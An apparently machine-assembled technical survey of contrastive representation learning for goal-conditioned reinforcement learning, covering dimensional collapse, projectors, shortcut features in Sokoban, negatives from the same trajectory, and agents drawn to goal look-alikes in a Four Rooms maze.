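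Suppose D = diag(4, 1) and A = diag(0.5, 2). Then D − A = diag(3.5, −1). If this matrix stays fixed, the weights on the first feature grow as e^{3.5t} and those on the second shrink as e^{−t}. At t = 2, the first have grown about 1,100-fold and the second have fallen to 14% of their starting value. The encoder discards the second feature, even though it varies between images, because the augmentation changes it more. It could discard colour for the same reason if the augmentation recolours images strongly enough.

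Jing and colleagues simulated 16 input features of equal variance and added noise to eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of W vanished. The real process is more complicated than the formula because the probabilities α change as the encoder learns. A nonlinear network might also find a stable pattern in features that are too noisy for a single matrix to use.

### Stacked layers

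The second mechanism can cause collapse even when D − A is positive in every direction. It needs at least two layers, so let the encoder compute W₂W₁x and write X for D − A. Gradient descent then gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀW₂W₁X and dW₂/dt = W₂W₁XW₁ᵀ

It follows that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ never changes. Both matrices keep growing while X stays positive, so this fixed difference eventually becomes negligible. The output directions of the first layer then line up with the input directions of the second. Each direction has one singular value in each layer, σ₁ and σ₂, and these grow together:

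dσ₁/dt = c σ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = c σ₂σ₁²

Here c is the strength of X in that direction. If the two values are equal, their product s, which is the overall strength of the direction, obeys ds/dt = 2cs². In a single layer, the strength would obey ds/dt = cs.

The square widens the gap between strong and weak directions. For example, suppose two directions have c = 1 and starting strengths of 0.25 and 0.0625, a ratio of 4. A single layer would preserve that ratio, but with two layers the strengths at t = 1.9 are 5 and 0.08, a ratio of about 60. In real training, the probabilities α_ij shrink once the model identifies most partners correctly, and learning slows. The weaker direction may therefore never catch up, even though it would help to tell images apart. This tendency of gradient descent to favour solutions with few dimensions is called implicit regularization.

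Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning*, extended the argument to graph networks with K layers. The growth rate of s contains the factor K·s^{2−2/K}, so the advantage of strong directions increases with depth. In small experiments, Jing and colleagues also saw more dimensions collapse when networks had more layers, with or without nonlinear steps between them. However, the deeper networks of Wang and colleagues performed much better in contrastive RL, so the ability to compute better features can outweigh the tendency to lose dimensions.

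### What the projector does

Dimensional collapse is most severe in the layer that feeds the loss. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) compared the singular values of successive layers. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer collapsed, while the layer before it looked almost the same as in a network with a projector. With a projector, the collapse moved to the projector's last layer.

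The projector thus protects the encoder, and the effect on accuracy is large. Jing and colleagues froze each trained encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its output. On ImageNet, accuracy was 66.5% after training with a nonlinear projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 51.5% with none.

"Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning" proposes DirectCLR, which has no trainable projector and applies the loss to a fixed subset of the encoder's outputs. The remaining outputs receive useful information through a shortcut connection that copies the previous layer's values forward. A classifier that used all the outputs reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for one that used only the subset in the loss. The paper acknowledges that its theory explains linear projectors but not why nonlinear ones work better.

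Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* that a good projector filters out information that the contrastive task doesn't need, so the encoder can keep it. Manna and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by narrowing the encoder's output directly, but narrowing alone was evidently not enough. With 312 of its 512 outputs fixed at zero, the encoder reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.5% for an unrestricted encoder without a projector and 86.1% for one with a projector.

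This matters for goal encoders because standard contrastive RL has no projector to discard. The loss compares the vectors ψ(g) directly, and the critic uses the same vectors to score actions. The agent therefore relies on the equivalent of SimCLR's 128-dimensional projector output, which comes from the layer most prone to collapse. A policy that receives an encoded goal could take it from an earlier layer, but the critic's scores would still depend on the last one.

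### Losses that reward spread

Another approach is to penalize collapse. Whitening rescales the outputs so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated, and related losses penalize correlations during training. These methods still need a projector. Manna and colleagues found that Barlow Twins, which is built around such a penalty, collapsed more than SimCLR when both were trained without a projector. They also tried a penalty that keeps the rows of the last weight matrix perpendicular. Without a projector, it raised accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 45.8% to 46.8%, while a similar penalty on every layer lowered accuracy to 44.7%.

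Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, found that methods with anti-collapse losses often had well-spread projector outputs but low-rank encoders. For example, an encoder might output (X, 0), where X is −1, 0 or 1. A projector can turn this into (X, |X|), which varies in two dimensions but contains no new information. They therefore apply a penalty directly to the encoder's output, based on the log determinant of its covariance matrix. This penalty grows without limit as the variance in any direction approaches zero.

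The toy goal encoder that computes (x, x²) and ignores y could also avoid such a penalty. If positions are spread evenly over a floor centred on zero, its two outputs are uncorrelated, so with suitable scaling they satisfy any loss that constrains only variances and correlations.

LeJEPA, a method from 2025, imposes a stronger condition on the vectors. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns by predicting the vector of one view from another, and it uses no negatives. Its anti-collapse term, SIGReg, projects a batch of vectors onto many random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. If every projection matches, the vectors spread equally in all directions.

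Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that SIGReg can miss severe collapse. They confined batches of 256 vectors to part of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to lower the penalty. Used as a statistical test, SIGReg accepted every batch that filled only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled only 32. Using more random directions did not help, because the batches were too small. When the vectors fill 48 dimensions, the variance of their projections depends on the direction, and across directions it has a variance of about 0.010. Random sampling alone produces a variance of about 0.008 in a batch of 256, which obscures the effect of collapse. In a batch of 1,024 it produces only 0.002, and at that size the test rejected the collapsed vectors.

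Das and Chaudhari also argue that a perfectly even spread is the wrong target because it would make a vector's length independent of its direction, while LeJEPA's pull between views gives ambiguous images shorter vectors. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, a stricter penalty raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.0%, and removing the independence requirement raised it further, to 81.0%. On the full ImageNet, their final method, PolarReg, matched the accuracy of earlier variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

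SIGReg clearly raises the rank of some networks. In *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), it raised the effective rank of another JEPA from 107 to 186. Whether the extra dimensions help depends on the task, because spreading the vectors out does not determine which features they contain. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) found that LeJEPA collapsed completely without SIGReg, with a classification accuracy of 31%, compared with 54% for a random untrained encoder. Every positive SIGReg weight tested prevented the collapse and brought accuracy to about 60%. However, the same encoders forecast worse than the random encoder on all five datasets.

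### From distorted images to later states

In contrastive RL, the positive example for a state is a later state from the same trajectory, so changes over time replace the changes made by augmentation. Features that change quickly within a trajectory should be the first at risk of being lost, while static features should survive. This is an inference from the linear model, since Jing and colleagues analysed only augmented images.

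We can also use the model to estimate how large the difference could be. Suppose a feature has variance v across the data and a correlation of ρ between a state and its later partner. The average squared difference is 2v between unrelated states and 2v(1 − ρ) between partners. At the start of training, when the model gives all candidates about the same score, the feature grows at a rate proportional to the first average minus the second, which is 2vρ. Contrastive RL uses separate networks for the state-action pair and the goal, but if both are linear, the same quantity drives growth: the covariance between a feature's value now and its value later.

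A static feature has ρ = 1. If the correlation of a changing feature after k steps is e^{−k/τ}, where τ is its correlation time in steps, then averaging over the goal-sampling distribution with γ = 0.99 gives ρ = 0.91 for τ = 1,000, 0.50 for τ = 100 and 0.09 for τ = 10. With equal variances, a static feature therefore initially grows more than ten times as fast as one with τ = 10.

The fast feature grows more slowly than the slow one, but it does not die out as in the augmentation example, because its growth rate is negative only if ρ is negative. Stacked layers can widen the gap. For example, a robot arm might open and close its gripper every few steps on a table whose colour varies between trajectories but not within them. An encoder could then represent mostly the table's colour and give nearly the same vector to two goals that differ only in whether the gripper is open.

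Sobal and colleagues made short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background and used InfoNCE to train an encoder to predict the next frame's vector from the current one and the dot's movement. When the background changed in every frame, the encoder ignored it, and a simple readout could recover the dot's position. When each video had its own fixed background, the readout failed. An encoder that copies only a fixed random background can satisfy both alignment and uniformity, because the background is identical within a video and differs between videos. An encoder can therefore use all its dimensions and still fail to represent the dot's position.

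Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced the failure and also found it in videos of a real pendulum. With strong fixed noise, the error approached that of random guessing, and longer videos of the dot did not help. They then took the negatives from other moments of the same video. A fixed background is then identical in every candidate, so it cannot help the model pick the partner. In the linear model, the background contributes zero to both D and A, so nothing drives its growth. With these negatives, the error came close to that of an encoder trained directly on the true positions.

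Even with this remedy, errors remained highest when the noise changed over about the length of a video, although longer videos reduced them. Each video must also cover enough of the possible states, and if the system returns to an earlier state, negatives from the same video push two identical states apart. These experiments support the inference but do not test it in a goal encoder, because they had no agent pursuing goals and the partner was only a step or so ahead. The inference also fits a contrastive encoder for the puzzle game Sokoban, which learned the walls of each level instead of the progress towards a solution.

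An encoder can lose a feature even if the right action depends on it. *Predictive Closure* (2026) describes an experiment by Pendharkar in which a visual cue determined which action earned a reward. The cue changed at random from one observation to the next, while the background changed predictably, and a JEPA's code retained almost no trace of the cue. The JEPA was not contrastive, and its training did not include the reward. *Predictive Closure* adds that whether a feature counts as slow depends on the time step, so the same feature can survive at one interval and disappear at another.

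In the extreme case, which *H-JEPA* (2026) calls slow-feature collapse, the code depends only on the background and is constant throughout an episode. All goals within an episode would then share one vector, even if the vectors of different episodes filled every dimension. To counter this, *H-JEPA* adds a loss for predicting the agent's action from the codes, since a constant code contains no information about the action. Sobal and colleagues found that an encoder trained to predict actions recovered the dot's position under every type of noise. In further tests with three dots, however, the encoder captured only the dot that the actions controlled.

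## Sokoban: an encoder that learns the walls instead of the progress

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level has its own walls, which never move, so the game is a good test of whether an encoder represents static features at the expense of changing ones. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a contrastive encoder on Sokoban and found that its vectors mainly recorded which level a state came from.

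The training set contains 100,000 recorded solutions on 12 × 12 boards with four boxes. The rules of the game are known, so the critic doesn't take an action as input. A single encoder ψ turns the current state and the goal into vectors, and the distance between them estimates how far the player is from the goal. As in standard contrastive RL, the positive example for a state is a later state from the same solution, and the negatives come from the other solutions in the batch of 512.

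Those other solutions almost always come from other levels, so the encoder can find the true partner by matching the walls. Its accuracy on this training task reached nearly 100% almost immediately. To check whether the vectors also tracked progress, Ziarko and colleagues ranked the states of each solution by vector distance from the final state and by the number of steps from it. The two rankings agreed poorly. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, each level's states formed a tight, isolated cluster. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, but the poor rank correlation supports the same conclusion.

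This is goal aliasing within a level. The encoder maps a state with one box in place and a state with three to nearly the same vector, although they require different pushes.

### Context and progress

Ziarko and colleagues write each state as s = (c, f). The context c stays constant through a trajectory, and f changes. In Sokoban, c contains the walls and the target squares, and f contains the positions of the player and the boxes. They assume that once the current state is known, the context adds no information about a later state:

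s_j ⊥ c | s_i for i < j

This holds in Sokoban because every state shows all the walls. It could fail for a robot whose camera sees only part of a maze.

Let X be a state, X₊ its later partner and C the context. The mutual information I(X; X₊) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about X₊. Its unit here is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The chain rule for mutual information gives

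I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X₊; C | X) + I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

The assumption makes the first term on the right zero, which leaves

I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

Ordinary contrastive training raises a lower bound on I(X; X₊), the total information the current state gives about the later one. Part of this, I(X₊; C), comes from the walls alone. A planner needs the remainder, which is the information the current state adds once the level is known.

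Suppose there are 1,024 equally common levels with 200 equally common states each, and that knowing the current state narrows its partner down to 20 equally likely states in the same level. The current state then provides ln 10,240 = 9.23 nats of information about its partner, of which the walls account for ln 1,024 = 6.93 and progress for ln 10 = 2.30. An encoder that learned only the walls would capture three quarters of the information but would not help solve a level.

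The number of pushes left depends on where the walls are, so the encoder must take them into account, but its output doesn't need to identify the level. Ziarko and colleagues call the context irrelevant to decisions, which is true only of that output.

### The limit set by the number of negatives

The walls can also use up everything that the loss is able to register. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE and derived the bound

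I(X; X₊) ≥ log N − L

where L is the loss and N is the number of candidates, including the true partner. The loss cannot fall below 0, so it can certify at most log N nats. That is 5.5 nats for N = 256 and 6.2 for N = 512. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that the estimate levels off at this limit while the true information keeps growing. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, add that the estimate falls short of the true value for any finite N, even when the limit is higher than the true value.

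In the example with 1,024 levels, the walls carry more information than the contrastive loss can measure with a batch of 256. If the 256 pairs in a batch each come from a different level, an encoder that records only the walls can score every true partner far above all the other candidates, so its loss can approach 0. Learning about progress would then barely reduce the loss further, and the gradient nearly vanishes.

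Now suppose the batch contains 128 levels with two pairs each. For every state, two candidates have the right walls. An encoder that encodes only the walls scores them equally, so its loss cannot fall below ln 2 (about 0.69), the same minimum as for the toy robot's encoder that ignored y. The loss can go lower only if the encoder separates states within a level, so the gradient pushes it to do that.

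The limit applies to the training signal, not to what the encoder can store. The best possible critic is the same for any number of negatives, as van den Oord and colleagues point out. Random batches sometimes contain the same level twice, and those rows penalize an encoder that encodes only the walls. But if each of the 100,000 solutions has its own level, only about one row in 200 includes a repeat in a batch of 512. Larger batches are an inefficient remedy because doubling the batch raises the limit by only 0.69 nats, although Wang and colleagues' deeper networks benefited from larger batches on a humanoid task.

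When a batch deliberately repeats levels, log N − L doesn't reliably estimate information. The bound assumes that the negatives are independent random draws, and *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that without this assumption the estimate can be too high or too low. The ln 2 floor comes from counting ties, so it doesn't depend on the bound.

### Negatives from the same trajectory

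Ziarko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called CRTR, which draws several pairs from each trajectory in the batch, so some of the negatives come from the same trajectory as the state. The number of pairs per trajectory is the repetition factor, which defaults to two. The change takes a few lines of code, and nobody has to specify which parts of a state belong to the context.

CRTR was tested in five domains. In Digit Jumper, the player crosses a grid of numbers, and each number sets the length of the next jump. In Lights Out, pressing a light also switches its neighbours, and the aim is to turn them all off. The last column of the table describes a planner that always moves to the neighbouring state whose vector is closest to the goal's, for up to 6,000 steps.

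| Domain | Training trajectories | Constant context | Success of CRTR without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 100,000 recorded solutions | Walls and targets | Low |
| Digit Jumper | Random paths on 20 × 20 grids | Numbers on the grid | Nearly all |
| Rubik's Cube | 21 random moves | None | All |
| 15-Puzzle | 150 random moves | None | Nearly all |
| Lights Out | 49 random moves | None | Nearly all |

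In their main comparison, Ziarko and colleagues used best-first search, which always expands the most promising position found so far. They compared CRTR with standard contrastive training, a supervised network that predicts the number of steps between two states, and DeepCubeA, an earlier method that learns the value of each position by looking one move ahead. On 1,000 problems per domain, CRTR was among the best methods in every domain and strictly the best in two. Its largest gains were in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two domains with a constant context, as the theory predicts.

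CRTR also helped on the Rubik's Cube, where every part of the state can change. With a budget of 6,000 positions, it solved 63% of cubes, compared with 54% for standard contrastive training. Ziarko and colleagues suggest that the parts of a cube that a few moves leave untouched act as a temporary context. In heavily shuffled cubes, counting the stickers that differ is enough to classify 90% of pairs correctly.

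The vectors also tracked progress better with CRTR, which clearly raised the rank correlation between vector distance and steps in Sokoban and Digit Jumper. On recordings of a robot hand manipulating objects, the rank correlation exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for standard training. To check whether this is a useful measure, Ziarko and colleagues made 96 short training runs in each of three settings, varying the size of the network and the way it compared vectors. Rank correlation predicted success well. The correlation between a run's rank correlation and its success was 0.89 on the standard Sokoban boards, 0.80 on larger ones and 0.90 on the Cube.

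Without search, CRTR took 449 moves on average to solve the Cube, although 26 are always enough. Standard contrastive training took 1,830, and the supervised network solved no cubes. On the 15-Puzzle, also without search, the averages were 82 moves for CRTR, 120 for standard contrastive training and 1,054 for the supervised network. Adding search shortened CRTR's Cube solutions but reduced the share of cubes it solved within the budget.

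Sokoban was the main failure without search. Ziarko and colleagues blame dead ends, such as a box stuck in a corner. The training data probably contribute, because they contain only successful solutions, so training never pushes unsolvable positions away from the goal. Another possible cause is that the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, while some pushes cannot be undone. However, using separate encoders for present and future states did not improve results.

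These experiments measure search and planning, not whether an agent arrives at a wrong goal. The Cube, the 15-Puzzle and Lights Out have the same solved state in every trial, so the planner has no second goal to reach by mistake, and a failure means only that it ran out of steps. In Sokoban, an encoder that gives all states of a level nearly the same vector would also give the available moves nearly equal scores, so the planner would be more likely to wander than to push the boxes to the wrong squares. A direct test would specify two different box arrangements in the same level and count how often the planner, given one as its goal, builds the other.

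### How many in-trajectory negatives to use

With a repetition factor of two and a batch of 512, each state has one negative from its own trajectory and 510 from others. Raising the factor above two reduced success only slightly in Sokoban but sharply in many of the other domains. Using only negatives from the same trajectory also worsened results.

How the negatives enter the batch matters too. Ziarko and colleagues tried keeping one pair per trajectory and adding an extra negative from the same trajectory, either a random state or its first or last state, but this worked poorly. With the scores of the extra negatives rescaled, the method matched CRTR on cubes scrambled with 10 moves but did worse on cubes scrambled with 15 or 20, and no variant worked well in Sokoban. They suggest that an added negative's vector can drift because it gets pushed away from the state without being pulled towards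 anything. In CRTR, every negative is also the true partner of another state in the batch, which keeps its vector from drifting.

The same effect appears in early work on speech recordings. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder to predict upcoming sound, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds from its vectors. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came only from other recordings with a mix of speakers, and 65.2% when they came only from the current recording. Like the walls in Sokoban, the speaker's voice identifies the true partner without revealing what the person is saying. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came only from other recordings of the same speaker, which supports this explanation.

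In *Scaling the Horizon of Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Cho and colleagues tested in-trajectory negatives in a setting closer to robotics. Their agent learned a critic and a policy while it practised stacking simulated blocks, which it moved directly without a robot arm. No feature of the scene was fixed, but in long tasks the state changed slowly. Choosing the candidate closest to the current state in raw coordinates identified the true partner almost every time, so the critic could do well without learning what the actions did.

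The success rate for stacking four blocks stayed below 20% with one or two pairs per trajectory. It rose substantially with six pairs and further with twelve, then barely changed up to 48. The counting argument suggests why two pairs may not have been enough. If a critic can recognize only the trajectory, learning to separate the states within it can lower the loss by at most ln 2 (0.69) with two pairs per trajectory and ln 12 (2.48) with twelve.

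Yan and colleagues combined twelve pairs with a smaller bonus for random actions. The resulting agent solved a long version of the four-block task. Standard contrastive RL made no progress on that task, and neither did PPO, a widely used algorithm that was given a hand-written reward. Deeper networks alone had not helped on four blocks, so the shortage of useful negatives had evidently limited the agent more than network size had. With the two changes in place, 32-layer networks improved results on some of the hardest tasks but made training less stable.

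### Other shortcuts

Walls are a shortcut feature, which means the encoder can solve the training task using them alone and gains little by learning anything else. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) tested this effect by adding a random number to each image as extra channels, identical in both views of that image. With fewer than 15 bits of added information, a contrastive encoder trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 ignored the photograph completely. The batch size needed to keep the loss from saturating grew exponentially with the number of added bits, in line with the log N limit. At 30 bits, the batch would have to contain more than a billion images.

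A shortcut can also be a large object. In another experiment from the same work, each image contained two handwritten digits, one of fixed size and one that the researchers enlarged. When both were 20 pixels wide, a classifier using the encoder's vectors recognized the fixed digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the fixed digit fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. A network trained with labels stayed at about 99%.

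In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that even with unlimited negatives, an encoder that discards a feature can reach the same minimal loss as one that keeps it, so adding negatives is not guaranteed to fix the problem. Their proof assumes vectors of length 1 and evenly distributed features. They also trained 33 encoders on images of coloured, textured shapes. Encoders with lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, so a falling loss may mean that the encoder is getting better at using the shortcut.

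Harder negatives reversed the pattern, so the encoder captured shape and texture better and colour worse. A second result by Robinson and colleagues explains why. If the true partner and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses it, meaning that the vectors have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. A vector alone therefore does not reveal that value. CRTR deliberately suppresses the walls in this way, but only partly, because most of its negatives still come from other trajectories.

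Suppressing the walls does no harm in Sokoban, since no player can turn one level into another. It could be a problem if a feature stayed constant in the data but the agent could change it. For example, if nobody switched a lamp during any recorded trajectory, negatives from the same trajectory would give the encoder no reason to separate "lamp on" from "lamp off". (The critic would have no examples of how to switch the lamp either, so keeping the two goals apart would not be enough to reach them.)

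### Negatives that look like the true partner

Negatives from the same trajectory share its context, but they aren't necessarily the ones the encoder is most likely to confuse with the partner. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) choose negatives that are likely to be confused with it. Their agent uses a world model, a network that predicts the results of action sequences, to pick the sequence with the best predicted result. The model can fail by giving nearly the same vector to two futures that look alike but have different outcomes. This resembles harmful aliasing, but it involves predicted futures instead of commanded goals.

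They therefore pair futures whose images look similar but whose hidden outcomes differ, such as two identical-looking corridors in different parts of a maze, and train the model to separate them. They also use two other types of hard negative: different actions from the same starting point, and futures with different predicted values. The table shows success rates in percent on a task of pushing a partly hidden object and on a maze with repeated corridors:

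| Training | Hidden object | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| All three types of hard negative | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| Without look-alike negatives | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| Random negatives only | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| Best method without this training | 65.1 | 67.3 |

Without the look-alikes, the other two types together did no better than random negatives, so the look-alikes seem to account for most of the benefit. The method's weakness is that someone must know which outcomes differ. Zhou and Zhang took this information from the simulator and acknowledge that they gave no competing method the same labels. So part of the advantage over those methods could come from the labels. The comparison with random negatives is more informative because both versions had outcome labels.

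*OnlyAct* (2026) learns action vectors from pairs of video frames without action labels. Each item has only four negatives, including a hard negative from the same video. When the camera is still, the method makes the positive by cutting the moving region out of both frames and pasting it onto a background from another scene. The positive then has a different background, while the hard negative usually has the same one, so an encoder that relies on the background does worse than one that ignores it.

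The loss also affects how well a model handles near-misses. *CWM* (Banerjee, 2026) trained a language model to score which actions are possible in a text-based science simulator. One version used InfoNCE and the other judged each action separately, with the same hard negatives for both. On test actions that differed from a valid one by a single word, such as "cool the water" instead of "heat the water", InfoNCE ranked the valid action first in 93.2% of cases and the other version in 86.5%. There was no difference on actions that the simulator plainly rejects. The result fits the idea that ranking candidates against each other helps a model tell similar actions apart, but the gap is only five of the 74 single-word cases.

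### The cost of false negatives

The more closely a negative resembles the true partner, the more likely it is to be a valid partner itself. Suppose a batch contains two pairs from the same solution, one from steps 10 and 14 and the other from steps 11 and 13. The state at step 13 is a valid future for step 10, but the loss treats it as a wrong answer, which makes it a false negative.

Occasional false negatives add noise but do not ruin the result. With enough data, the critic learns how much more often a state appears as a true partner than as a negative, so a common future can still score highly. The noise is greatest in short trajectories. In a 21-move Cube scramble, two randomly chosen states are within two moves of each other about a fifth of the time. This may be one reason high repetition factors hurt there. It cannot be the only reason, because Yan and colleagues used 48 pairs per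 trajectory without a noticeable loss, even though their blocks moved slowly.

Goals given in words make false negatives much more common. *PRTS* (2026) uses contrastive RL with language instructions as goals. All trajectories of a task share the same instruction, so a batch often contains many state-action pairs that correctly match one goal. *PRTS* treats all of them as positives and gives more weight to those near the end of a trajectory. It reports that simply multiplying each pair's loss by such a weight was not enough, because training still pushed all states of a task towards the same similarity with the instruction. The critic would then identify the task but not how close the robot was to finishing it, much as the Sokoban encoder identified the level but not the progress.

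## Four Rooms: an agent drawn to a place that looks like its goal

The Sokoban results don't show whether confused vectors send an agent to the wrong place or only slow it down. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving part of a maze the same vector as the goal and recording where the agent went. The agent often went to that part of the maze, even on its way to the true goal.

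The experiment came out of a puzzle about exploration. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) trained contrastive RL agents to pursue one difficult goal in every episode, with no reward and no easier goals along the way. In one task, a robot arm must pick up a block and place it in another bin. A random policy never completed any of the three robot-arm tasks in 75 million steps, but the trained agents first succeeded after about 3,000 to 16,000 attempts. Long before that, they had learned to move the hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up. The critic had not yet seen the goal then, so its scores for the goal should have been meaningless, but something was still guiding the agent.

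### Goal similarity as a reward

Bastankhah and colleagues trace the guidance to goal similarity, the inner product ψ(s) · ψ(g) between the vector of a state and the vector of the goal. Their Theorem 1 shows that an agent that maximizes the critic's score also maximizes the goal similarity it collects along its path. The proof assumes that training aligns the vector of a state-action pair with the average vector of the states that follow it:

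φ(s, a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

Here s_f is a later state, drawn with the usual geometric delay. Taking the inner product with ψ(g) and writing out the average over delays gives

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f) · ψ(g)] = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)]

The left side is the critic's score, and the right side is, up to a constant, the expected return of an agent that earns a reward of ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) at every step. Nobody programmed this reward, and it is well defined even if the agent has never reached the goal. The later states come from past behaviour, so each policy update favours the next action that would be best if the agent then behaved as before.

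The assumption can hold exactly only if every state that can follow (s, a) has the same vector, because all vectors in this version of the algorithm have length 1, and an average of such vectors has length 1 only if they are identical. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified setting where different trajectories share no states. They also analyse the opposite extreme, in which the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. The average vector of the later states then still points along φ(s, a), but its length is only about 1/d for d dimensions, or 0.016 for 64. This factor is the same for every action, so the best action doesn't change. Trained encoders probably lie between these extremes.

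The theorem implies that the agent can prefer a place that only resembles the goal. Suppose that γ = 0.99, the goal is 20 steps away, and a look-alike with a goal similarity of 0.9 is five steps away. Suppose also that the agent stays wherever it arrives and that all other states have a similarity of zero. Going to the goal then has a value of 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, and going to the look-alike has a value of 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.86. The agent prefers the look-alike because it is closer. If the goal were 100 steps farther away than the look-alike, any similarity above 0.37 would be enough.

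### Changing the vectors by hand

Four Rooms is a square maze of four rooms connected by narrow gaps. In the main experiments, the agent is a point that moves continuously through it. Bastankhah and colleagues fixed the vectors of a patch in the top-right room at ψ(g). The agent visited that room much more often than in a control run without the patch. Even when it reached the true goal, it often detoured into the patch first.

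The maze and the commanded goal were the same as in the control run, so the difference in behaviour must come from the vectors. Since the policy received the goal state itself, the patch attracted the agent through the critic's scores. The usual success rate would understate the effect, because an episode counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any point, however long it spends elsewhere.

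Training can produce look-alikes by itself, though the planted patch does not show this. The evidence comes from a test in which Bastankhah and colleagues left the vectors alone and moved the agent's starting point close to the goal at several stages of training. The agent headed for the nearest region with high goal similarity, even when it could have reached the goal by a shorter path. Some of these false targets may have disappeared by the end of training.

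Low similarity to the goal repels the agent. When every state in one room was given the vector −ψ(g), the agent avoided that room during both training and testing and found another way to the goal. This worked with either the top-right or the bottom-left room. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the technique to keep an agent out of dangerous areas without designing a reward, though they call the results preliminary. An encoder could also produce the effect by accident if it gave low similarity to the only corridor that leads to the goal, and the agent might then avoid the corridor.

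### How exploration removes false targets

An untrained encoder gives nearly all states the same vector, so at first the whole maze looks like the goal. The agent would then have no reason to leave its first room. According to Theorem 2, the agent leaves because training lowers the goal similarity of places it has visited without finding the goal.

Suppose the vectors of all visited states and state-action pairs start as c ψ(g) plus independent noise. The shared part, c ψ(g), adds the same amount to every score in the InfoNCE table, so it cannot help identify the true partner. The gradient leaves it unchanged and strengthens the parts that match each pair with its own future, which makes the vectors longer. The algorithm then rescales them to length 1, shrinking every part, including the shared one. If each update lengthened the vectors by 1%, c would fall to 37% of its starting value after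 100 updates. Eventually c reaches zero, and the vectors of the visited states are at right angles to the goal's vector.

The proof assumes many dimensions, large batches, small training steps and a fixed goal vector. It also depends on rescaling the vectors, which Liu and colleagues did not do in their original algorithm, so Theorem 2 doesn't fully explain why their agents explored so well.

To check the theorem without a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues built a tabular version that stores a separate vector of 16 numbers for each state. In Four Rooms, they commanded the agent to reach an imaginary goal, a random vector that belonged to no state. All the states' vectors started close to this goal and then moved away, beginning with those in the room where the agent started and ending with those in the room it reached last. Vectors for states in the same room stayed close together.

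They also used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three locations without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the agent found the solution, the states it visited most had the lowest goal similarity. Afterwards they had the highest, because the goal appeared as the true partner of states on the successful path and training pulled their vectors towards the goal's vector. The same early pattern appeared in the block-and-bin task, where the robot hand moved to regions of high goal similarity and the similarity of those regions then fell.

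An agent that keeps learning can therefore correct some of its confusions. It goes to a place that looks like the goal, fails to find the goal there, and the resulting data make the place less attractive. This resembles R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that assumes every unvisited state gives the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise.

### When the correction fails

The planted patch stayed attractive because the experimenters held its vectors fixed, so visiting it could not change them. Freezing an encoder makes all its mistakes permanent in the same way, including when the frozen encoder computes the agent's reward. How much this hurts performance depends on what the encoder learned before it was frozen. Swaminathan and colleagues trained a new policy on encoders they had frozen after 50 million steps in the same maze. The new policy reached the goal in 23.0% of episodes, compared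 with 25.4% for a policy and encoders trained together from scratch. This was a single run, and the encoders had plenty of time to lose their worst false targets before they were frozen.

An encoder trained on a fixed dataset can still change, but only in response to places the data cover. The agent doesn't have to collect the data itself. In one experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues trained an agent entirely on the experience of a second single-goal agent running in parallel, and it learned to reach the goal consistently. It succeeded less reliably with data from R-MAX or another classical exploration method. The second agent's data probably worked well because its encoder started with the same kind of mistake, so it visited the places the learner also needed to rule out. An ordinary dataset might contain no visits to a particular encoder's false targets.

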